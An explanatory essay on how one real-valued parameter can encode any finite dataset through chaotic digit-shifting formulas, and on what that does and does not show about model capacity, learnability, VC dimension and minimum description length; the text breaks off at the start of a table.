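# Whether one real-valued parameter can encode arbitrary information, and what that shows about a trained model

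## Storing, computing and learning a mapping are three different questions

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. A real number has endlessly many digits, so a formula with a single real parameter can reproduce any finite dataset. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a short formula that does this. This undermines the common practice of treating the number of parameters as a rough measure of how much a model can hold.

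What this shows about a trained model, such as a language model with billions of weights, depends on the question. One can ask whether some setting of the parameters stores a given mapping from inputs to outputs, whether a machine can compute that mapping, or whether training will find it. People often confuse these questions and can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to another.

### A formula with adjustable numbers

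The straight line y = ax + b is a simple model with two parameters, a and b. Its function class, meaning all the mappings it can produce as the parameters vary, contains every straight line except the vertical ones. A mapping is expressible if some parameter setting produces it. For example, the mapping that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7 is expressible because a = 2 and b = 1 produce it. No straight line passes through the points given by the squares (1 to 1, 2 to 4, 3 to 9), so the model cannot produce that mapping however it is trained.

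The parameter-function map assigns to each parameter setting the mapping it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define it formally and explain that it matters because training searches among parameter settings, while the properties of interest, such as performance on new examples, belong to the mapping. For y = ax + b, each line has exactly one setting. If the same model is written as y = acx + b, with c as a third parameter, a slope of 2 can come from a = 1 and c = 2, from a = 4 and c = 0.5, or from infinitely many other pairs. Neural networks have a great deal of this redundancy. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of all settings that give one function the function's neutral space.

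Parameters produce outputs only in combination with the fixed part of the formula. Suppose someone packs the slope and intercept of y = 2x + 1 into one number, 0.21, and adds a rule that the first digit after the decimal point is the slope and the second is the intercept. The model now has one parameter instead of two, but it still produces the same line, and there are still two digits to store. A fixed rule like this, which turns stored digits into outputs, is called a decoder.

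The usual way to train a model is gradient descent. For the three examples above, let the error be the average squared difference between the line's outputs and the correct ones. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 0, the error is initially 27.7. The gradient consists of the rates at which the error changes as a and b change, which here are about −22.7 for a and −10 for b. At each step, gradient descent multiplies each rate by a chosen step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives a ≈ 2.27 and b = 1, and the error drops to 0.33. A few hundred more steps bring a and b very close to 2 and 1.

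### How many bits a number holds

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A string of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, and anything that can take only N different values holds at most log₂ N bits. A mapping from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output assigns an output to each of 2⁷ = 128 input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such mappings, and specifying an arbitrary one takes 128 bits. A model that can represent all of them needs at least 2¹²⁸ distinguishable parameter settings, regardless of how many parameters it has.

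How many values a parameter can take depends on what kind of number it is. A mathematical real number has infinitely many digits, with no limit on how many may matter. An arbitrary-precision number, which is implemented in software, has finitely many digits, limited only by the computer's memory. Processors normally work with fixed-width floating-point numbers, or floats, and every float in a given format occupies the same number of bits.

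A float is a number in binary scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the significand (the digits), and the rest give the exponent, which sets the position of the binary point. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, starts from the fact that finitely many bits can represent infinitely many reals only approximately. For example, the binary expansion of 0.1 repeats forever, so 0.1 falls strictly between two neighboring floats, and the machine has to use one of them instead. The layouts below follow Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*.

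| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Total bits | Distinct values, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 64 | 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) |
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 32 | 2³² (about 4.3 billion) |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 65,536 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 65,536 |
| E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 256 |

The last column uses "at most" because formats reserve some bit patterns for special values such as infinity. A 64-bit float holds at most 64 bits, and a 16-bit weight at most 16. A single exact real can hold unbounded information, but a float in any fixed format cannot. An arbitrary-precision number can too if it may grow without limit, but then the memory it needs grows with the data.

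Boué states that the single parameter needs about 8,000 bits, or some 2,400 decimal digits, to encode 1,000 data points at 8 bits each. Standard floats hold far fewer bits, so the program needs a library for arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Those 8,000 bits would fill 125 ordinary 64-bit floats.

Finite precision limits whole models as well as single numbers. Two 16-bit parameters can specify at most 2³² different straight lines. A network of fixed design with n weights of b bits each can produce at most 2ⁿᵇ different mappings, a huge but finite number for any modern network. Park and colleagues observe that most theory about what neural networks can express assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas the parameters of a network on a real computer come from a finite set.

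That set has been shrinking. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) traces the progression in language-model training from 16-bit floats to 8-bit and now to 4-bit formats, which recent NVIDIA chips support directly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained in a 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, but blocks of numbers also share a scale factor, so storage averages a little over 4 bits per number. The large matrix multiplications use the 4-bit values, while training also keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

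When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. When they left the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the same recipe ran to a trillion tokens, and the final training loss was less than 1.2% worse than that of a model trained entirely in 16 bits. Results like these give little support to the idea that a language model's abilities are stored in the least significant digits of its weights.

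### Information and computability

Counting bit patterns gives an upper limit on how much information a number can hold. A particular string of digits may contain less, and there are two standard ways to measure how much it contains.

The Shannon information of a random source is the average number of bits per message that the best possible code needs, given the probability of each message. A fair coin yields 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47.

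The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. It is defined for individual strings and uses no probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the digits of π as an example of low complexity, since a short program can print any number of them, while a record of n fair coin tosses almost always needs a program about n bits long. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, but no program can compute the complexity of every string.

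Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity can differ by any amount. A source that emits only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of Shannon information, yet, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, each message can be arbitrarily complex. A parameter set to exactly π has infinitely many digits, but they contain almost no information, so an infinite expansion does not guarantee that a parameter stores infinite information.

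The standard definition of computability uses the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as an abstract device with finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape, which reads and writes one symbol at a time by following a finite table of rules. Most computer scientists accept that if a step-by-step method can compute something, some Turing machine can too.

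In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) introduced the computable numbers as those whose decimals "are calculable by finite means". In modern terms, a number is computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any desired precision. π and e are computable, and so is every root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. But almost every real number is uncomputable, because all the Turing machines can be listed as machine 1, machine 2 and so on, while no such list can include all the reals. One example is the number h between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Each digit of h has a definite value, but no Turing machine can print them all, because none can decide for every program whether it halts.

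### Three claims with different quantifiers

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, separates expressibility, computability and learnability by their logical form. Each is a claim that something exists, and the three differ in what must exist and what it must hold for. Let g be a mapping.

The storage claim is that some parameter setting makes the model's output equal g(x) at every input x in question. It doesn't require anyone to know that setting or have a method of finding it. Zhao adds that the claim means nothing until someone fixes the function class, since the class of all functions trivially contains every g. The decoder must also be fixed in advance, because anyone who can choose it after seeing the data can write the data into the decoder and store nothing in the parameter.

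The computation claim is that some machine of a stated kind, given any input x, halts and outputs g(x), or an approximation as close as requested if g(x) is a real number. A straight line can satisfy the storage claim without satisfying this one. The line y = hx, whose slope is the uncomputable number h, is expressible because it belongs to the class of functions y = ax + b with real parameters. But its output at x = 1 is h, so no Turing machine can compute it. The kind of machine matters, because an imaginary machine that held h exactly and did exact arithmetic would produce that output in one multiplication.

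The learning claim is that this training procedure, on these data, reaches a setting whose mapping is g or close to it. The claim is about the setting where training stops, so it can be false even if a good setting exists elsewhere. A mapping is learnable, in the sense that matters for a trained model, if a stated procedure finds it or a close approximation from a feasible amount of data and computation. Zhao uses a stricter definition from learning theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires one algorithm to succeed for every target in a class, every distribution of examples and every tolerance.

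Zhao gives the AES cipher as an example of a mapping that is computable but hard to learn. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples of inputs and outputs alone. A learner with unlimited computing time could.

The values a = 2 and b = 1 store the mapping y = 2x + 1 exactly, and the gradient descent described earlier found them from three examples with a step size of 0.1. With the same model and data but a step size of 0.2, each step overshoots by more than the last. The error goes from 27.7 to 41.1 to 61.0 and keeps growing, so training never reaches those values, even though the model can still store them.

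Training can also fit its data perfectly and still learn the wrong mapping. Suppose the step size is still 0.1 but the only example is that 1 goes to 3. Because the input is 1, each step changes a and b by equal amounts, so if both start at zero, both end at 1.5. The resulting line fits the example perfectly but gives 16.5 at x = 10, where the target gives 21. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0 instead, the same procedure on the same example ends at the target, a = 2 and b = 1. The starting point determines which of the many perfectly fitting lines training reaches. A learner's tendency to reach some mappings rather than others that fit equally well is called inductive bias.

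If no parameter setting produces a mapping, training cannot learn it exactly, though it may find a useful approximation.

Three views of the one-parameter formula accept its arithmetic but focus on storage, computation and learning respectively. On the information-theoretic view, a parameter holds only as many bits as its precision allows and the data supply, so the formula moves information without adding capacity. On the computability view, exact real weights would let a network compute mappings that no Turing machine can. On the third view, training rather than capacity determines which mapping a model ends up with, since large enough networks can approximate almost any function.

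## The case that one real number can hold any dataset

Boué's formula works because a number's digits can hold a list of values, one after another, and a fixed rule can read them back. It can encode any finite dataset, and a small case is easy to check by hand.

### Writing samples into digits

The method starts from a list of numbers. A digital sound recording is already one, and an image becomes one when someone writes out its pixel values in a row. Boué subtracts the smallest value from each number and divides by the range, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Recovering the original units requires keeping the smallest value and the range.

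The next step is to write each value in binary and keep only the first τ digits. Binary places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so 0.101 means 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. Dropping the rest lowers a value by at most 1/2^τ, so each extra digit kept halves the worst possible error. Joining the blocks of τ digits end to end gives one long binary number, α.

Reading the samples back takes only doubling. Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. If one then throws away the whole-number part, the digit that crossed the point disappears. Chaos theorists call this step the dyadic transformation, or the bit-shift map. After τ doublings the first block is gone and the next one stands directly behind the point. Counting samples from 0, the decoder for sample k is therefore

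2^(kτ) · α mod 1,

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the point.

The output consists of the block's τ binary digits followed by the digits of all the later blocks. The original sample begins with the same τ digits, so it differs from the output by less than 1/2^τ.

With τ = 3, the samples 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875 are 0.101, 0.010 and 0.111 in binary. Joining their digits gives α = 0.101010111, which equals 343/512, or about 0.67. Each step to the next sample multiplies by 2³ = 8. The last column repeats the decoding with the final binary digit of α changed from 1 to 0, which makes α 342/512.

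| k | 8^k × 343/512 | Part after the point | First three binary digits | Sample | Output if α = 342/512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 101 | 0.625 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 5.359 | 0.359 | 010 | 0.25 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 42.875 | 0.875 | 111 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 | 000 | (none) | 0 |

The three outputs differ from their samples by 0.045, 0.109 and 0, all less than the limit of 1/8. Keeping only the first three digits of each output recovers the samples exactly.

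Changing the last digit lowers α by 1/512, or about 0.002. The output for k = 0 falls by the same amount, but the output for k = 1 falls by 0.016 and the output for k = 2 by 0.125, because every doubling also doubles the error. This sensitivity to small initial differences is characteristic of chaos, and it is why α must be exact to the last digit. With 1,000 samples of 8 bits each, an error in the 2,000th decimal digit would ruin the samples near the end of the list but cause no visible error in the early ones.

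The row for k = 3 shows an attempt to decode a fourth value, but only three were encoded. The output is 0 because α has only nine binary digits and the first three samples used them all. It would have been 0 whatever the samples were, so it isn't a prediction of how the list continues.

### A smooth formula that does the same thing

The bit-shift decoder jumps each time a 1 crosses the binary point, so it is not differentiable there. Boué wanted an ordinary differentiable formula and found one through the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. The version used here sends a number z between 0 and 1 to 4z(1 − z).

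This looks nothing like shifting digits, but a change of variable turns one into the other. Put z = sin²(2πβ) for some number β. Then

4z(1 − z) = 4 sin²(2πβ) cos²(2πβ) = sin²(2π · 2β).

The first equality holds because 1 − sin² is cos², and the second follows from the identity 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ. One step of the logistic map on z therefore doubles β. The mod 1 step can be ignored because changing β by a whole number changes the angle by full turns, which leaves the sine unchanged. After kτ steps, the starting value sin²(2πβ) becomes sin²(2^(kτ) · 2πβ).

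Now let α be the starting value, so that 2πβ = arcsin √α. Writing x for the position in the list gives Boué's formula:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α).

To encode a dataset, Boué inverts the change of variable, replacing each sample s with arcsin(√s)/2π. He keeps τ binary digits of each result, joins these blocks into a single number β, and sets α = sin²(2πβ).

With τ = 8, the samples 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875 become 0.1451, 0.0833 and 0.1925, whose 8-bit blocks are 00100101, 00010101 and 00110001. Joining the blocks gives β ≈ 0.14485 and α ≈ 0.62346, though the decoder needs more digits than shown here. At x = 0, 1 and 2, the formula returns about 0.623, 0.247 and 0.870.

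The smooth version is less accurate for the same number of digits. Since sin²(2πβ) can change up to 2π times as fast as β, the error limit rises from 1/2^τ to π/2^(τ−1). At τ = 8, the limit is 0.025 instead of 0.004. At τ = 3 it would be 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the nine-digit example would not work with the smooth version. The smooth version also wastes some digits because the transformed samples never exceed 1/4, which is why all three blocks above begin with two zeros.

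The curve's smoothness also doesn't make it a sensible guide to values between the samples. At x = 0.5, halfway between the samples with values 0.625 and 0.25, the formula combines the last four digits of one block with the first four of the next as if they were one block. The output is about 0.83, higher than both neighbors.

### What Boué encoded, and what lay beyond the data

Boué used the formula to draw animals as scatter plots, play back a male voice saying "Hello world", and produce small color pictures resembling the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection for testing vision models. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. At 8 bits per number, that is 24,576 binary digits, or about 7,400 decimal digits, since a binary digit is worth about 0.3 of a decimal digit. Boué uses the same conversion to get 2,400 decimal digits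 for 1,000 samples. Some of the parameter values used in the demonstrations have tens of thousands of digits.

The length of α is proportional to both the number of samples and the bits of accuracy for each sample. Boué checked the error limits on 50 random numbers, which took 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, to encode. Every output stayed within the limits.

Boué also tested the formula on data outside the fitted list, after encoding 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, in a parameter of about 230 decimal digits. The formula matched those 95 days closely, but from the 96th day on its outputs jumped randomly within the range of the earlier prices.

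The outputs past the end of the data look random here and were 0 in the worked example, but the cause is the same. A parameter cut off after 230 decimal digits still gives an arcsine with infinitely many binary digits. The first 760 or so encode prices, and the rest are only a by-product of the rounding.

Boué concludes that all the information goes into α "without any compression or 'learning'". The number is a copy of the training data in another notation, and the formula decodes it. Boué calculates α directly from the samples rather than by gradient descent, which would have great trouble finding it.

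This makes the formula an extreme case of memorization. A useful model of share prices would have to capture some regularity, even a crude one such as tomorrow's price being close to today's. The construction uses no regularities, so it encodes 95 real prices the same way it encodes 95 random numbers, and the parameter needs just as many digits.

### Piantadosi's theorem

Boué extended a result by Steven Piantadosi, then at the University of Rochester. Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) also uses the logistic map. It proves that, for any accuracy ε greater than 0, a single formula with one parameter θ can fit every finite set of points (x, y) in which the x values are different whole numbers, 0 or larger, and the y values lie between 0 and 1. For each such set, some θ between 0 and 1 brings the formula within ε of every point.

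The theorem is strong because the accuracy is chosen first, then the formula, and then the data. Only θ may depend on the data, so the decoder is fixed in advance, as required.

*How to fit any dataset with a single parameter*, on the physics blog telescoper (2021), notes that Boué's version has two parameters, α and τ. Only α has to change from one dataset to the next, however. The choice of τ depends only on the accuracy wanted, and with τ fixed at 8 the same formula works for every list, so τ is part of the decoder.

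The restriction to whole-number inputs matters more in practice. Boué's formula reserves a block of digits for every whole number up to the largest x in the data, even where there is no data point. Storing two points, at x = 0 and x = 1,000,000, would take about eight million binary digits at τ = 8. Measurements at fractional inputs need to be relabeled with whole numbers first, and the list of labels is extra information that must be stored outside the parameter.

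Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) quotes Piantadosi describing the equation as "not novel mathematically". His conclusion is about statistical practice. He argues that counting parameters fails to measure a model's complexity when the range of permitted models is even slightly broad.

Counting parameters is a common way to measure a model's complexity. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, adds the same penalty for every fitted parameter, however many digits it has. Applied mechanically, the criterion would rank Boué's formula above a straight line on almost any dataset, because the formula has fewer parameters and a nearly perfect fit.

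### Elephants and a number that answers every question

The elephant among Piantadosi's scatter plots refers to an old joke. In 1953 the physicist Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi some calculations that agreed well with experiment. Fermi was unimpressed and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who used to say he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. As Jin and Yuan (2024) explain in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, the point was that a model with enough adjustable numbers will match the data whether or not it has any physical meaning.

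People have since tried to draw the elephant with four parameters, but the number used can depend on how parameters are counted. One attempt used four complex numbers, which Jin and Yuan count as eight parameters because each complex number consists of two real ones. They set Piantadosi's single parameter aside as meaningless for their problem because it is in essence an encoding, with the shape written into hundreds or thousands of decimal places.

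Their objection suggests that von Neumann's remark is about parameters of the sort physicists usually fit, such as a mass or a coupling strength, which are known to a handful of digits. Four numbers with five digits each can distinguish 10²⁰ cases, which is many, but not enough for every possible drawing. The remark becomes absurd only if a parameter can have as many digits as it takes to encode the drawing.

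In 1927, the French mathematician Émile Borel applied the same idea to every question that can be written in French. These questions can be listed by ordering all possible texts by length and then alphabetically. In *How real are real numbers?*, Chaitin describes Borel's number as the real number whose nth binary digit is the answer to the nth yes-or-no question on the list.

Most strings of letters are not questions, and some questions have no answer, such as "Is the answer to this question 'No'?" In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin therefore uses five digits instead of two. The nth digit is 0 if the nth string is not proper English, 1 if it is not a yes-or-no question, 2 if it has no answer, 3 if the answer is yes, and 4 if the answer is no.

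Borel's number, like Boué's α, is a single parameter with a simple decoder. Boué could build α from samples he already had, but building Borel's number would require already knowing the answers to all questions, which would make the number unnecessary. Borel's number also has infinitely many digits that matter, whereas any finite dataset needs only finitely many.

Borel meant the example as a criticism. According to Chaitin, he wrote about the number ironically and saw no reason to believe in it. He thought something should count as a real number only if a finite number of words can single it out. There are far more real numbers than finite texts, so almost all real numbers fail his test.

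*Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) also uses Borel's number to illustrate how much information a typical real number contains, and argues from this that real numbers represent nothing physical. Even if one rejects that argument, measurement precision limits how many digits a physical quantity can store. Chaitin puts the most accurate physical measurements at about 15 digits, so nobody could store Boué's 2,400 digits in the length of a rod or the voltage on a wire.

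### The sine classifier and VC dimension

Machine learning researchers had a one-parameter example well before Piantadosi's. It comes from the study of classifiers that put each input into one of two classes, +1 or −1.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of the representational capacity of a class of classifiers, and it does not involve counting parameters. A class shatters a set of m points if it contains a classifier for each of the 2^m ways to label them with +1 and −1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest size.

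A straight line in a plane can classify points by labeling those on one side +1 and those on the other −1. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) explains that such lines can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. In n dimensions, the corresponding flat boundaries have VC dimension n + 1. This is close to the number of parameters needed to specify one, but VC dimension and parameter count do not match in general.

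Burges describes a classifier by E. Levin and J. S. Denker that has one parameter, α, and outputs +1 when sin(αx) is positive and −1 otherwise. It can reproduce any labels on any number of points at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. One value that works is α = π(1 + Σ10^i), where the sum is over each point i labeled −1.

Suppose the labels for 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are −1, +1 and −1. The recipe gives α = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1011π. Multiplying α by the three points gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. None of these is an exact multiple of π, so the sine of each is negative if the whole-number part of its coefficient is odd and positive if it is even. The whole-number parts are 101, 10 and 1, so the outputs are −1, +1 and −1, which match the labels.

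The decimal digits of 1011 encode the labels. Multiplying by 0.1 or 0.01 moves the decimal point, and the sine shows whether the digit just before it is odd. This is Boué's decoder with a decimal shift instead of a binary one. Because the method works for any number of points, the class has infinite VC dimension.

The class has infinite VC dimension, but it still cannot fit every dataset. Burges shows that it fails on four equally spaced points, x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels +1, +1, −1 and +1. Let δ be α modulo 2π. The first two labels require δ to be between 0 and π/2, and the third then requires it to be at least π/3. Then 4δ is between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the output at x = 4 is −1 instead of the required +1.

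Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, says the sine class can separate any finite set of labeled points, but Burges's example shows that this is too strong. Infinite VC dimension requires only that some set of each size can be shattered, and the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are especially easy to shatter with a sine. Piantadosi's theorem does cover equally spaced points. In his formula and Boué's, the position x appears in an exponent, so moving from one whole number to the next shifts a whole block of digits, while in sin(αx) equal steps in x only add equal angles.

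A central theorem of statistical learning theory links VC dimension to prediction. If a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples drawn independently from one fixed source, the error on the training data is very probably close to the error on new data for every classifier in the class, whatever the source. No such guarantee exists when the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the sine classifier. The sine classifier can match its training labels perfectly, but on this theory the match is no evidence that it will do well on new data.

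A model can still predict well without such a guarantee, however. Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbor classifier, which stores all its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It too has infinite VC dimension and fits any labels perfectly (unless two identical inputs have opposite labels), yet it often predicts well. So unlimited capacity cannot be the whole reason Boué's formula failed on the 96th day of share prices. Nearest neighbor bases each prediction on similar training examples, whereas Boué's decoder reads the next block of digits, which has nothing to do with the data.

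### Does this refute Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. When Piantadosi's paper appeared, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) that it shows the razor is wrong. He reasoned that even a model with one parameter can overfit, matching chance features of a dataset as well as any real pattern. So a model with fewer parameters is not necessarily preferable, even when it fits at least as well.

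The premise is right, but the conclusion follows only if simplicity means having few parameters. A parameter can be a single yes-or-no answer or a number with 2,400 digits, and it is odd to count both equally. If we measure simplicity by counting digits instead, Boué's formula loses its advantage. It needs about 8,000 bits to reproduce 1,000 samples of 8 bits each. A straight line with two 16-bit parameters needs 32 bits, plus the bits that record how far the samples stray from the line. When the data really do follow a line, the line is by far the simpler description. Boué recommends a measure of this kind, called minimum description length.

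More generally, a parameter count can't measure a model's flexibility, because the count can change when only the notation does. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that choosing parameters means choosing an encoding, and that there is no special reason to treat any one encoding as the right one. The straight lines y = ax + b, for example, can also be written with three parameters, or with one if it has enough digits to hold both a and b.

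VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on which labelings the class can produce. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses it to defend a version of Occam's razor for function classes. A class of low capacity has better learning guarantees, so anyone who wants those guarantees has a reason to keep the class simple. By this standard, the sine classifier is as complex as a class can be, so the principle counts against using it.

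Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the theory with Alexey Chervonenkis, drew a conclusion closer to Tabarrok's. Sterkenburg quotes him as writing in 1998 that Occam's razor "perhaps should be discarded" from the statistical theory of inference. Vapnik, too, took the razor to be about the number of free parameters. He and Sterkenburg accept the same theorems and disagree mostly about whether a principle about capacity should still be called Occam's razor.

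Sterkenburg's defense of the razor is limited because capacity is a property of a class of functions, not of a single function. A class of two functions has a VC dimension of at most 1, however complicated the functions are. The theory therefore supports searching a small class, but it gives no reason to think that the simpler-looking of two curves is closer to the truth. Many people understand the razor in that second sense, and the one-parameter formula doesn't settle whether they are right.

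Piantadosi advises scientists to constrain their theories independently of the data and to think carefully beforehand about which models to compare, advice that Tabarrok quotes with approval. Choosing the models in advance is not enough, because a scientist could commit to Piantadosi's formula before taking any measurements and still fit whatever data came in. The chosen class of models also has to exclude some possible results.

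Karl Popper required scientific theories to be falsifiable, meaning that observations could prove them wrong. He equated a theory's simplicity with its degree of falsifiability, and believed that theories with fewer parameters were more falsifiable. But a formula with one parameter can fit any finite set of whole-number observations to a chosen accuracy, so having few parameters does not guarantee falsifiability.

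## The case that a parameter holds only the bits that precision and data give it

In the information-theoretic view, a parameter can hold no more bits than its precision allows. A trained parameter usually holds far fewer, because the data determine only its first few digits.

### Counting the settings a decoder can tell apart

With N samples of τ bits each, there are 2^(Nτ) possible datasets, and Boué's fixed decoder needs a different value of α for each. Specifying one of these values takes Nτ bits, which is the size of the data, so the formula saves no space.

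A more sophisticated decoder would not help with data in general. It could give short codes to some datasets, such as those in which all the samples are equal, but there are too few short codes to cover most datasets. With any decoder, at most about 1 in 500 possible datasets can have a code ten or more bits shorter than the data. A decoder saves bits only on data with a pattern that its designer anticipated.

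Noise has a similar effect to rounding. Suppose someone stores α as a voltage that drifts by one part in a million, with τ = 8. Each step to the next sample multiplies the error by 2⁸ = 256, so the error is 0.000001 in the first sample, 0.000256 in the second, 0.066 in the third and about 17 in the fourth. Samples range from 0 to 1, so the fourth is lost entirely. An 8-bit sample needs an accuracy of about 0.004, so the first two samples survive whole and the third keeps about four of its bits. The total is about 20 bits, which is log₂ of a million. With 1,000 samples, the other 997 would be lost, and a voltage 256 times as steady would preserve only 8 more bits, the equivalent of one sample.

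The late digits of most numbers carry no data. Herbst, Møller and Svane (2023) proved in *How many digits are needed?* that when a number is drawn at random from a smooth probability distribution, the digits after the first n become indistinguishable from fair coin tosses exponentially fast as n grows. For example, suppose the density rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the number goes from 0 to 1. The first binary digit is then 1 three times out of four, but the probability of any event that depends only on the digits after the tenth is within 0.0004 of what coin tosses would give.

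So if the process that sets a parameter has some smooth random spread, the parameter's late digits are noise. They have high Kolmogorov complexity, like a record of coin tosses, but contain no information about the dataset. Boué's α avoids this only because he calculated every digit from the samples.

### What a parameter costs in an ordinary model

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned this kind of bit counting into a method for choosing between models, now known as the minimum description length principle. Asensio Ramos, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, explains it through a sender who has to transmit a dataset to a receiver. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever the model gets wrong. The length of the message is

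L = L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model, including its parameter values, and L(D|M) is the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. The principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

An exact real parameter would make L(M) infinite, so the sender has to round it. Coarser rounding reduces L(M) but makes the model fit worse, which increases L(D|M), and finer rounding does the opposite. The best compromise depends on how precisely the data determine the parameter.

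Suppose the data are 10,000 measurements of one quantity between 0 and 1, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The average of the measurements has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. The total message is shortest when the sender rounds the average to a grid with a spacing of about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.0035. This grid has about 289 values, so the parameter takes about 8.2 bits. Rounding lengthens the rest of the message by only 0.72 bits on average. Each further binary digit would add one bit to the parameter, but all of them together could save at most those 0.72 bits.

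Asensio Ramos argues that it makes no sense to encode a parameter more precisely than its standard error. The standard error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so n observations justify about ½·log₂ n bits for a fitted parameter, plus a constant that depends on the noise and on the range of possible values. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the standard error and justifies one more bit. A million observations fix a parameter to about one part in a thousand, or about 10 bits.

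Boué's parameter, α, gains bits from data far faster than an ordinary parameter does. A thousand observations give an ordinary parameter about 5 bits and give α 8,000 bits. With four thousand observations, the ordinary parameter would have about 6 bits and α would have 32,000.

Asensio Ramos tested the principle on 512 noisy points from a curve made of five sine and cosine waves, the fastest with frequency number 14. Each candidate model included every wave up to some frequency number p, with two parameters for each frequency. By the ½·log₂ n rule, each parameter takes 4.5 bits. Raising p to about 10 rapidly shortened the description of the errors, and the total length was smallest when p was about 14 or 15, close to the true value. Beyond that, extra waves mostly fitted noise, and their parameters added more bits than they saved.

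### The Fisher-information term

The ½·log₂ n rule is only the leading term of a longer expression, and the rest depends on how strongly the parameter affects the predictions. The leading term alone would make Boué's formula look simple, because the formula has only one parameter.

Fisher information measures this sensitivity. If a small change in a parameter greatly changes what the model predicts, each observation reveals a lot about the parameter, and its Fisher information is high. *Model selection by minimum description length* (2018) credits Rissanen with a 1996 approximation that uses it. *Theory as Data Compression* (2026) gives the formula for the complexity of a model with k parameters and n observations:

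complexity ≈ (k/2)·log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. I(θ) is the Fisher information per observation at the setting θ. It is a single number when k = 1 and otherwise a matrix, with determinant det I(θ). The integral adds up the square root of det I(θ) over all permitted settings.

With one parameter, the standard error is about 1/√(n·I(θ)), so integrating √(n·I(θ)) over the parameter's range gives the number of standard errors that fit into it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* accordingly interprets complexity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in the model, where two settings count separately only if they could be told apart from data.

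For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives a complexity of 2.22 bits for ten tosses. Ten tosses can therefore distinguish about 4.7 values of that probability, although infinitely many are possible. Rissanen's approximation gives 1.99 bits, which is a little too low because the sample is so small. For a million tosses, it gives 10.3 bits, or about 1,250 distinguishable values.

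The formula's results differ widely among one-parameter models. The table assumes 1,000 observations at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on (Boué's count starts at 0), with random errors of standard deviation 1/256, or roughly 8-bit accuracy.

| Model | Effect of a small parameter change on the output at x | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
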